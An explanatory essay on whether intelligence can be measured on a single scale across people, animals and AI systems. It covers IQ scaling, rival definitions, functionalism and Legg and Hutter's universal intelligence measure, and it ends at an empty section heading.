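# Whether intelligence is a single measure that can be compared across biological and artificial systems

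## What it would mean to measure intelligence on one scale

Intelligence, in the ordinary sense, is the ability to learn, reason, solve problems and cope with new situations. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century. Biologists look for it in animals with mazes, mirrors and puzzle boxes. Computer scientists compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best known of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Some developers hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's, though definitions differ. Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, in *The limits of machine intelligence* (2019), use the term for AI that can solve almost all the tasks humans can. Gignac and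 Szodorai, in *Defining intelligence* (2024), describe AGI as a reflection of what artificial systems' performances on different tasks have statistically in common.

Since one word covers all these efforts, people readily ask whether a crow is smarter than a dog, or whether a chatbot has become smarter than its users, and by how much. These questions have answers only if intelligence can be measured on a single scale.

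### Three separate claims

Someone who calls an AI system smarter than most people is making three claims: that intelligence is one property rather than a loose name for several, that it comes in amounts that fall on one scale, and that this scale is the same for people, animals and machines. A person can accept only the first claim, or accept the first two and reject the third.

Intelligence could be a single property that does not come in degrees, like being alive, since a dog is not more alive than a fern. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reprints a 1952 dictionary entry in which J. Drever found intelligence, at its lowest, wherever an animal or a person is aware, however dimly, that its behaviour bears on an objective. This criterion separates creatures that have intelligence from those that lack it, but does not rank the ones that have it. To describe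 degrees of intelligence, Drever needed a second criterion, the complexity or abstractness of the relationships that the individual can grasp.

A property that comes in amounts need not apply to everything. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, but air and seawater can't be ranked this way. Likewise, people might have different amounts of intelligence on a scale that doesn't apply to honeybees. The psychologist Edwin Boring was cautious about animals for a similar reason in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). Because a rat's success in a maze depends partly on a special ability, he would not call the maze an intelligence test until correlations had established a link.

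A scale can cover every sort of system without measuring intelligence as a whole. One can count how many digits a child, a chimpanzee and a computer retain and compare all three on one scale, but that scale measures only memory span. One can also combine unrelated measurements into a single number that measures no property, such as the average of a man's height, age and bank balance.

### What each kind of scale allows one to say

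A number on a scale carries more information when fewer other numbers could have been used in its place. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) uses this idea to classify scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information. On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. Grades of 1, 2 and 4 could as well be 1, 4 and 16. An interval scale also fixes the relative size of the gaps, so the allowed changes have the form x′ = ax + b, with a greater than zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so the only allowed change is multiplication by a positive constant, x′ = ax, as in converting feet to inches.

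| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Example | What one could then say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals | "A is smarter than B" |
| Interval | Order and equal gaps | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | "A is smarter than B, and C is as much smarter again" |
| Ratio | Order, equal gaps and ratios | Length, weight | "A is twice as smart as B" |

The last statement is much stronger than it sounds. A day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as a day at 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Measured from absolute zero, the warmer day's temperature is about 3.5 per cent higher.

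Stevens treated intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. He thought it unnecessary to define zero intelligence, because the human attributes psychologists measure usually exist to a degree that is large compared with the differences between people. This is reasonable when comparing people. But when the comparison includes worms, thermostats and software, people often disagree about whether a thing has any intelligence at all, and a scale without a zero cannot settle that.

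It is doubtful whether IQ scores have even equal intervals. A table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, adapted from a later work by Stevens, lists raw test scores under "ordinal" and standard scores under "interval" with a question mark. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* rates IQ as ordinal at best because it lacks additivity, the requirement that a ten-point gap represent the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, calls IQ an interval scale but also writes that a change from 100 to 103 is not the same as one from 133 to 136. Those changes would be equal on an interval scale, so his example favours the ordinal reading.

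Haier adds that nobody has a ratio scale of intelligence yet. He hopes for one, and points to the psychologist Arthur Jensen's proposal to replace test scores with response times in milliseconds on simple standard tasks. Milliseconds have a true zero, and researchers can time a chip as well as a person. But the argument for using them relies on the finding that faster processing goes with higher intelligence in people. A chip that responds in a microsecond is faster than any human, but it may be doing something very simple.

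### How a test score becomes an IQ

IQ was originally a quotient. Testers divided a child's "mental age", the age at which an average child does equally well, by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. This made no sense for adults. Modern testers instead give the test to a large sample of people, rank the raw scores within each age group, and convert each rank to the matching position on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. *Reliability and validity of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based neuropsychological assessment* describes these steps using five-year age groups, and notes that the widely used Wechsler test for adults relies on the same conversion. A person in the middle of their age group scores 100, and a person two standard deviations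 higher, in roughly the top 2 per cent, scores 130.

A variant of the method skips the ranking and measures distance from the average. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* gives the example of a ten-year-old with a raw score of 10 on one subtest. Ten-year-olds in the reference sample average 24.31, with a standard deviation of 3.37, so the child's score is (10 − 24.31) / 3.37 = −4.25 standard deviations from the average. On a scale with IQ's mean and standard deviation, that is about 36. The same raw score from a much younger child would convert to a higher figure, because that child would be compared with others of the same age.

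As Haier points out, someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30 per cent smarter than someone with an IQ of 100. An IQ of zero would be an extremely rare score, nearly seven standard deviations below the average, but it would not mean an absence of intelligence. The bell curve of scores does not show that the tests measure a natural quantity either. Testers who norm scores by rank impose the curve themselves, and even when it appears without that step, it proves little. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) remarked in *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests* that flipping a coin ten to thirty times for each child and counting the heads as the score would produce much the same curve.

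The reference group for an IQ test also changes over time. Raw scores have risen over the generations, so publishers have to update their norms, and the same answers give a lower IQ when compared with a newer, higher-scoring sample.

If an LLM takes the test, we can accurately say what share of the sampled thirty-year-olds it outscored on those questions, but this places the model in a human ranking where it does not belong. The Conversation's *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?* makes this complaint about intelligence scores in general and calls for tests that take no species as the baseline. Ranking machines only against each other would not help much. Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute measure because, as they observe in *Universal Intelligence*, some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and new technology keeps changing the group being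 compared, so a machine's "IQ" would shift even if the machine stayed the same.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, have since tried to build measures that do not depend on any population. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand that a task can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. An LLM rates every task from 0 to 5 or more on each rubric, and a system's ability is the level at which its success rate drops off. Zhou and colleagues describe these as ratio scales. That claim depends heavily on the rubrics, because level 4 would have to be in some sense double level 2. Even if the claim holds, the method gives each system a set of separate scores rather than an amount of intelligence.

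### What the rival definitions let in

A scale of intelligence requires a definition of intelligence, and there are many. Legg and Hutter collected 71, of which 18 came from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The most famous is Boring's: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed a broader definition. He accepted that some competent army surgeons had low intelligence by this definition because their scores were low. He did not consider this a slight, because he regarded skill and knowledge as separate matters.

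On Boring's definition, a creature that nobody has tested has no measured intelligence, and an LLM with a high score has a great deal. The definition also makes it impossible for a test to mismeasure intelligence, a possibility most researchers want to allow for. They speak of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, and benchmarks often fall short on it. Zhou and colleagues report that one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5 per cent on a benchmark called GSM8K, 59.1 per cent on GPQA and 13.3 per cent on the hard part of OlymMATH. The creators of all three present them as tests of mathematical reasoning. OlymMATH requires much more reasoning than GSM8K, while GPQA also requires knowledge of the sciences, so a low score on GPQA need not come from weak reasoning.

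The other definitions conflict on cases such as a crow that uses tools and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

- For the AI researcher Marvin Minsky intelligence is the ability to solve hard problems. Chess at that level is surely hard, so Deep Blue is in.
- Pei Wang, also an AI researcher, requires adaptation to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. The crow does this daily. Deep Blue, with its rules fixed and the whole board in view, looks like a poor candidate.
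- Lewis Terman, who produced the American version of the first modern intelligence test, meant abstract thinking. That is doubtful for the crow.
- Anne Anastasi, a psychologist, meant the combination of abilities that people need to survive and advance in a particular culture. Neither the crow nor the computer has a place here, and a person's intelligence might change on moving abroad.

Definitions of intelligence also differ on whether to count the knowledge an LLM already has. V. A. C. Henmon included "knowledge possessed", of which an LLM has an enormous amount. Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity, so by his definition that knowledge is not enough to show intelligence, and one must also see what the model can newly learn.

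Legg and Hutter argue that definitions of intelligence disagree less than they seem to. Many describe, in different words, an agent that interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and can adapt to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter therefore define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". There is a good deal of truth in their argument, but the definitions still disagree about whether Deep Blue is intelligent, and about the more basic question of whether there is one intelligence or several. Jensen called intelligence a general factor that runs through all types of performance (roughly, what scores on different mental tests have in common), while Howard Gardner defined *an* intelligence because he believed there were several.

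### Mechanical power and athletic fitness

Mechanical power, the amount of work done in a given time, is a model of a common scale. A horse that raises 75 kilograms by one metre every second delivers about 735 watts, and so does an electric motor that does the same. Setting the scale does not require a sample of horses. An engine that is not turning delivers zero watts, and a 1,470-watt motor can raise twice the load at the same speed. The choice of task hardly matters, since measurements from lifting, pumping and milling agree once gearing and losses are accounted for. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, noted that people had learned to isolate length and weight in soldiers, bricks and chlorine molecules alike, but denied that anyone had done so for intelligence.

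Lippmann compared intelligence to athletic ability. He imagined a committee asked to measure, in an hour, the athletic capacity of boxers, marathon runners, high divers, billiard players and everyone else. The committee settles on a sprint, a jump or two, a throw at a target, a punching machine, a dummy to tackle and some clock golf, and averages the results. Lippmann granted that the average might give some clue to athletic ability, but the committee would have to prove this by showing that the average correlated with success in actual sports. The result would also depend on the choice of events and their weights. An athlete who wins every event ranks first under any set of weights, but whether a sprinter ranks above a marathon runner depends on how much running of each kind the committee includes.

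Measuring intelligence on one scale is more difficult when the subjects are not all human, because some of them cannot take the same tests. Shevlin and colleagues describe this problem in animal research. The mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection, works only for species with reasonable eyesight, and a tool task that suits a primate's hands has to be redesigned for a bird's beak. Comparisons with artificial systems are harder still, because those systems lack even the evolutionary heritage that animals share.

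Boring compared intelligence to power. He described a special ability such as arithmetic as a machine that puts the power to a particular use, and people who work slowly but well as climbing a hill in low gear. His evidence was that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Lippmann's committee would have found the same pattern in athletic tests, since the best performers would beat the worst in nearly everything, but that would not have given the committee a scale for horses. Correlation among people is therefore not enough to establish power in Boring's sense across different kinds of system. For intelligence to resemble mechanical power, quite different kinds of tests would have to agree on which of a person, a crow and an LLM has more, and by how much, without relying on a human ranking. Calling one "twice as smart" as another would also require a true zero. If intelligence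 is more like physical fitness, a crow and an LLM can still be compared one ability at a time, wherever both can take the same test.

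## Defining intelligence without reference to material

A scale that covers people, crows and LLMs needs a definition of intelligence that leaves out a system's substrate, the material it is made of. If intelligence were defined as something that brains do, an LLM would have none, however well it performed, and there would be nothing to compare.

The usual argument for such a definition comes from functionalism, a view in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the part it plays in a larger system. Hunger, for example, is whatever state results from lack of food and leads an animal to look for some. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that an octopus can surely be hungry, though its nervous system is so unlike a mammal's that the physical state involved is probably different. If so, hunger can't be one particular kind of brain state.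 Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state.

Applied to intelligence, the argument runs:

1. People attribute intelligence to a system because of what it can do, or because of how its internal states are organised.
2. Systems made of different materials can have the same organisation, and with it the same abilities.
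3. So intelligence does not, by definition, require any particular material.

The conclusion nearly follows from the opening premise alone, since a definition based only on abilities and organisation does not require neurons. Multiple realizability matters in practice because, if only neurons could support the right organisation, silicon systems could not be intelligent even though the definition would allow it.

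Going by what a system can do is different from going by how it is organised. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in an astronomically large table of sensible conversations. It would talk as an intelligent speaker does, with almost no internal organisation. Someone who goes by ability alone, as Alan Turing's conversational test for machines does, has to call it intelligent. Someone who goes by organisation can refuse. (John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who manipulates Chinese symbols by rule, targets the appeal to organisation too.)

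Neither version settles whether a system is conscious. An octopus that opens a jar shows the same ability whether or not it feels anything. Some functionalists extend their view to consciousness, but that requires a separate argument.

### An octopus, an ant colony and a computer program

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived about 600 million years ago (Hoffmann, 2023, *Fighting human hubris*). Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and its brain does not match ours part by part. Yet some octopuses carry halves of coconut shells across the seabed and assemble them into a shelter when they need one, although the shells make walking awkward and give no protection on the way. Anyone who calls this intelligent is judging by what the animal does.

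The octopus is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require a human sort of brain. It is weaker evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on material, because octopuses and people both think with neurons. The main difference is in how those neurons are arranged, which is a problem for anyone who defines intelligence by organisation. The two animals have different circuits, but at a coarser level both take in information, store it and use it to choose what to do. That coarser description also fits a robot vacuum cleaner. Cremer (2024) similarly argues that whether people and deep learning, the method behind LLMs, work alike depends on the level of abstraction. A definition by organisation therefore has to specify a level, and functionalists do not agree on one.

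An ant has only about 250,000 neurons, but a colony can find a short route to food. Ants returning with food leave a scent trail, and other ants prefer the stronger trails. Ants on a shorter route get back sooner, so the scent there builds up faster and draws more ants, while the scent on the longer route evaporates. No ant compares the two routes. Programmers have copied this procedure into software that searches for short paths through networks, with numbers in place of scent. The same organisation therefore works in two materials, but it is very simple, and its transfer does not show that anything as complicated as a human mind could be transferred too.

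It is harder to say whether the colony is intelligent. It solves the problem, but many people lose interest when they learn that each ant follows fixed responses to chemicals. It is also unclear which system to assess, since one ant alone could not solve the problem.

Multiple realizability is close to trivial for a computer program. The same program runs on chips of different designs, and a clerk could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper. GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, had about 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), according to *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Producing one word takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, so at one multiplication a second the clerk would need more than 5,000 years for each word. A definition of intelligence can therefore ignore material, even though material heavily affects what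 a system can do in practice.

It is less clear that a program is organised like a human mind. Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes LLMs as mimicking only the brain's language abilities. The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher compares the brain to a Swiss Army knife and an LLM to an excellent corkscrew. The comparison fits recent systems less well because developers have added image input and stored memory.

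One can accept the functionalist argument and still deny that present AI is intelligent. Holm and Banerjee (2024), in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, hold that intelligence can exist in carbon or silicon and find it in plants and cities, but say that AI is not intelligent. An essay for the Long Now Foundation argues against the stronger view that nothing a model does could make it intelligent. Anyone defending that view has to either reject ability as the basis for attributing intelligence or name a further condition that no model could meet.

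### Parallel definitions for people and machines

Computer scientists often define AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that require human intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai object that this definition is circular until someone defines human intelligence. Bender (2026) argues that the idea of human intelligence is itself ill-defined and rooted in race science and in the belief that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities.

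Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive [processes]". They define artificial intelligence in the same way, except that an artificial system achieves the goal through computational algorithms. "Maximal" means the best a person or system can do, which may be well above what they usually do. In people, overall intelligence correlates at only about 0.45 with how much they typically engage in intellectual activity. "Novel" excludes goals that the person or system has practised for. On this view, a bar exam measures achievement rather than intelligence, since the candidates have studied for it.

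Both definitions include capacity, novelty and success, but they differ on who has the capacity and by what process. The difference in process is a problem for a common scale. If perception and cognition are computations, as many functionalists believe, one definition could cover both human and artificial intelligence. If they are not, the two definitions describe different properties, and amounts of one can't be compared with amounts of the other. Gignac and Szodorai lean towards two properties, since they call human intelligence a psychological construct and artificial intelligence a computational one. They also criticise Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition for leaving out the mechanism, but that omission is part of why the definition can apply to systems made of any material.

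As worded, neither definition covers an octopus. The simplest fix is to drop the mention of process and define intelligence as any system's maximal capacity to achieve novel goals. That would cover the octopus, and perhaps an ant colony too, if a branch fallen across its trail counts as a novel problem.

In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai judged that the evidence pointed to artificial achievement and expertise more than to artificial intelligence, because developers often train AI systems on the content of the tests. The same objection would apply to a person who had seen the questions beforehand.

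### Whether survival needs set the standard

Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, argues that survival needs most fundamentally shape an evolved species' intelligence and are the proper measure of it. Artificial systems lack an evolutionary history, so their designers would have to supply an equivalent, either by representing it explicitly or by replicating it. Deery finds it unclear how anyone could do either, and concludes that nobody can currently build a system that is intelligent in anything like the way animals are.

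This is an argument against judging intelligence by abilities alone. It would not apply to a silicon system that had evolved and had needs of its own, so it is not an argument against silicon as such. Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, similarly contrasts living things, which harness energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, with current AI systems, which pursue only the goals that people assign to them. But he treats this as a difference in agency, which he thinks bacteria and slime moulds had long before cognition evolved. So one could agree that AI systems have no needs of their own without agreeing that they have no intelligence.

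Survival is also a doubtful measure. Gignac and Szodorai point out that human skin adapts to sunlight by tanning, which nobody considers intelligent. Measuring intelligence by survival alone would also rank bacteria above people. Philosophy Now's *The Astrobiological Cat* reports the biologist Ernst Mayr's argument that bacteria, which seem unintelligent, survive planetary catastrophes, while human cleverness creates risks such as nuclear war.

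Deery could answer that the question is how well a species' intelligence serves its particular needs, and that a bacterium's needs require very little intelligence. That seems a fair answer, but a crow's intelligence would then be measured against the needs of crows and an octopus's against the needs of octopuses, with no common unit. This would undermine comparisons among animals as much as comparisons with machines.

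The claim that survival needs shape intelligence also raises the question of whether intelligence requires an evolutionary history. Suppose someone assembled a crow this morning, atom for atom like a wild one. It would find food and use tools just as well, although it did not evolve. If this crow is intelligent, evolution explains how crows became intelligent but isn't part of what intelligence is. The example doesn't count against Deery's other claim, because the new crow would have all the needs of an ordinary one.

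### Whether thinking can be separated from bodies and other people

Mitchell doubts that cognitive ability can be separated from physical and social ability. In The Yale Review she writes that most people in AI have treated bodies, drives and engagement with the world as irrelevant to intelligence, and that the success of LLMs has encouraged this view. She says that people seek information, intervene in the world and care about the consequences. LLMs do none of this, and they fail in ways that people don't. In 2025 researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse.

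Failures like these suggest that an LLM's abilities are organised differently from a person's, which matters if intelligence depends on how abilities are organised. But they don't show that lacking a body causes them. A robot that learned arithmetic from the same texts might make the same mistake with the kiwis. Mitchell herself said in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that she would never have dreamed AI could get this far by training on human language and images. Even if intelligence requires a body, that body need not be biological, so a machine could have one.

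In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026) responds to interviews in the magazine Undark with five experts, most of whom considered human and machine intelligence fundamentally different. He complains that they never explain what makes the difference, such as how people attach meaning to words if machines do not. Downes believes the two are fundamentally the same, with limited differences due to physical composition. He doesn't argue for this, and a difference that nobody can yet explain may still be real.

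The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* presents the social side of the objection, arguing that human intelligence is mainly collective. Scientists depend on shared methods and a shared language, and groups can outperform their most capable members. The article says that AI systems process information in isolation, but this is no longer true in general, since developers now run groups of AI agents that exchange messages. Noema's *AI Is Evolving* also treats intelligence as fundamentally social, but applies the idea to AI agents as well as to brains and societies.

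If intelligence is largely collective, a fair comparison has to be between individuals or between groups. Comparing an LLM trained on the writing of millions with one person is a little like comparing an ant colony with one ant. Mitchell describes a view on which the comparison makes even less sense, because LLMs are cultural technologies like writing or libraries.

### Whether intelligence is only a label

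The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, argue that intelligence is a label people attach to a jumble of independent traits that helped human ancestors survive, rather than a single property that can be defined. People apply the label when they see a problem solved in a way they did not expect. A ground squirrel looks clever when it chews shed rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its fur, which disguises its scent, but not when it freezes in front of a car. Both are inflexible responses that usually keep squirrels alive. Similarly, people stopped regarding chess as a mark of true intelligence once computers could beat grandmasters.

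This is a convincing account of how people use the word, but it doesn't follow that intelligence exists only in the observer. Desmond and Haslam give the example of *Portia*, a jumping spider that plans a complicated route to its prey and keeps to it even after losing sight of the prey. They stress that the discovery changed human expectations, but the spiders had been doing this all along. The ability therefore didn't depend on anyone being surprised by it.

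Human interests may determine which abilities count as intelligence without determining which systems have them. The word "edible" works in a similar way. What it covers depends on human digestion, but whether a particular mushroom is edible is a matter of fact that people can get wrong. Holm and Banerjee observe that people consider themselves smarter than other animals because they have defined intelligence by the tasks they care about. Dogs process smells far better than people do, whether or not anyone cares about that ability.

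The claim that the traits are independent is a greater threat to a single scale. In a child, skilful tool use is a good sign of planning and numeracy, because these develop together. Desmond and Haslam warn against assuming the same of a sea otter. If these abilities vary independently in other species, there may be facts about each ability but none about how much intelligence the otter has overall. Leaving material out of the definition doesn't solve this problem, because a set of unrelated abilities can also be defined without mentioning neurons.

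### Why the definition does not supply a test

Even if everyone agreed that intelligence is a system's maximal capacity to achieve novel goals, a tester could observe only what the system does on a given occasion. That performance depends on the system's senses and motivation, the time allowed and how it learns what to do. Mitchell, in her Quanta Magazine interview, lists the difference between performance and competence among six principles for testing AI.

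An octopus's arms can touch and taste, and can move without direction from the brain. To find out whether the brain can also direct them, scientists built a transparent maze. To reach the food, an octopus had to put an arm out of the water, where its chemical sense was no help, and guide the arm by sight. Most succeeded. In an ordinary maze, the arm might have found the food by taste, so success would not have shown whether the brain had directed it.

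Testers can also overlook a source of information. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading people's faces, and that he failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Mitchell describes a similar case in AI. Researchers found that a system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers could do so without the diagrams, apparently because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

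Motivation is a problem because a test can reveal a subject's maximal capacity only if the subject makes a full effort. Octopuses learn rather slowly in laboratories, yet some captive octopuses seem to work out within minutes that they can put out bright lights by squirting water at them. Hoffmann suspects that the experiments don't motivate the animals. An LLM doesn't get bored or hungry, but its score can depend on how the tester words the question and how much computation they allow.

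A time limit also makes comparison difficult. A computer can try thousands of answers in the ten minutes that may suit a person, while an ant colony may need hours to settle on a route. With no limit, a machine could solve some puzzles by trying every possibility.

It is difficult to instruct a test subject because doing so can make the task less novel. A tester can tell a person what to do, but has to train an octopus with rewards, and by the end of the training the task is no longer new. In one well-known study octopuses opened a bottle to get food, but according to Hoffmann this worked only with animals that had opened containers before. An LLM can process written instructions, but outsiders rarely know what its training data contained. In 2026 an AI system combined two areas of mathematics to solve a long-standing problem posed by Paul Erdős. Mitchell considers such a combination creative,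 but she isn't sure how to talk about transfer to new problems when a system has been trained on nearly everything in the field.

Gignac and Szodorai recommend testing with a novel task that has objectively correct answers and the same procedure for everyone. This works reasonably well among people, who mostly have similar senses and can follow the same instructions. An octopus would score zero on a written test because it cannot read. If the tester adapts the procedure for the octopus, someone has to show that the two versions measure the same ability and are equally hard, and the definition provides no way to do this. Hoffmann reports that slight changes to a task can alter the results even within one species.

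Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that this is clear once people make fair comparisons and avoid anthropocentric bias. In a fair comparison, it is easy not to disqualify a system for being made of silicon, but much harder to choose tasks, time limits and instructions that favour neither side. Different choices could change which side comes out ahead.

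## Success across many environments, and whether humans are general

A tester who cannot find a fair selection of tasks could try to count success on every possible task instead. Legg and Hutter attempted this with a formula based on their definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula gives a single number to any system that can receive signals and respond to them, whatever it is made of.

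### How the measure works

In the formula, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a rat, a program or a person pressing keys. The environment is whatever the agent deals with, such as a maze or a game of chess. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the rounds. If they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

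The reward replaces instructions, as food does for an octopus in a laboratory. An agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, but it has to find out what earns reward in each environment, so every test partly measures how well it learns.

An agent's success in one environment, V, is the total reward it collects there, averaged over chance events. Which of two agents does better can depend on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning only 0.2 per round, and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to about 900. To avoid picking a stopping point, Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Rewards in such an environment must eventually dwindle or stop, and how fast they do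 so determines how much early success counts.

The formula covers all environments that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance. Since there are infinitely many of these, they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give each one the weight 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print it in a loop. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion. Each additional bit halves the weight. The whole measure is then

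Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its "universal intelligence", and the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, people taking an intelligence test may have to say what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, perhaps without knowing it. Legg and Hutter consider this part of intelligence, and their weights ensure that agents that guess this way do well on average.

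A simple environment can be hard. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation is quite short, though it would take far too long to run, and nobody could beat it. A very complicated environment can also be easy, if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure because it succeeds in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all the others. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic program would score higher. This program keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action. A version that also remembers earlier rounds would do even better, since it could learn, for example, that it gets a reward whenever it alternates between two actions. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. It considers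 every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by 2^(−K), and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

Legg and Hutter did not know how people would rank on their measure of intelligence. Much of the human brain is specialised for input from human senses, so they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### How the choice of programming language changes the ranking

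The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. In theoretical work, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the machine used to measure K is called the "reference machine". An example with three environments shows why the choice of machine matters. A specialist collects the full reward of 1 in environment A and nothing in the other two, while a generalist collects 0.5 in all three.

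| Environment | Specialist's V | Generalist's V | K and weight, machine 1 | K and weight, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 (0.25) | 5 (0.031) |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 4 (0.063) | 4 (0.063) |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 5 (0.031) | 2 (0.25) |
| **Specialist's total** | | | **0.25** | **0.03** |
| **Generalist's total** | | | **0.17** | **0.17** |

The specialist is more intelligent on machine 1, but the generalist is more intelligent on machine 2, by a factor of more than five. The agents are the same in both cases, and the ranking changes because machine 1 happens to have a short way of describing A, and machine 2 a short way of describing C. The example also shows that the measure doesn't automatically favour generalists, since a specialist scores higher if its one environment has enough weight.

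The choice of machine affects the weights, even though mathematicians usually regard it as harmless because of the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator. In the toy case, no K changes by more than 3 bits. That is negligible for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but the weights depend exponentially on K, so a 3-bit change in K changes a weight by a factor of eight.

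This does little harm in pure prediction. A program that predicts the next digit of a sequence receives the actual digit whether or not its prediction was right, so its mistakes gradually correct a bad starting assumption. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. An agent that acts is worse off because it observes only the results of the actions it takes.

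Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can make even AIXI perform badly. They built a reference machine that gives great weight to an environment in which any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI that uses this machine follows the routine as long as its expected reward stays above a small threshold, so it never learns that departing would have been safe. With the threshold at a thousandth of the maximum reward, this machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the programs of an ordinary one.

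Someone can rig the measure as easily as the agent, by choosing a suitable reference machine. Suppose AIXI's first action is to go left. The chosen machine could give 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment where going left first earns a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action earns the maximum for ever. AIXI then scores no more than 0.001, while an agent that goes right first scores at least 0.999. By a related method, Leike and Hutter show that the choice of machine can bring the score of any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

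Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine could change how agents rank, but they expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and one could object that nobody would choose them. But it is hard to say what a natural machine is. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to identify the most basic machines by imagining machines that simulate one another, with shorter translators more likely, and looking for a stable distribution. No such distribution exists. One could instead require the machine to have a short description, but the length of that description depends on which other machine is used to describe it.

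Lippmann's athlete who wins every event ranks first however the committee weights the events, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does better than another in every computable environment. If two agents behave differently, there is a first situation in which they choose different actions. Some computable environment leads to that situation, then gives the first agent the maximum reward forever and the second agent none, and another environment does the reverse. So if every computable environment counts, no agent outranks another until someone chooses weights.

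This seems to me the most serious problem with the measure as a single scale. It covers both biological and artificial systems and, unlike IQ, doesn't depend on a human reference group, but the ranking depends on a choice that the theory doesn't determine.

### Approximating a measure that nobody can calculate

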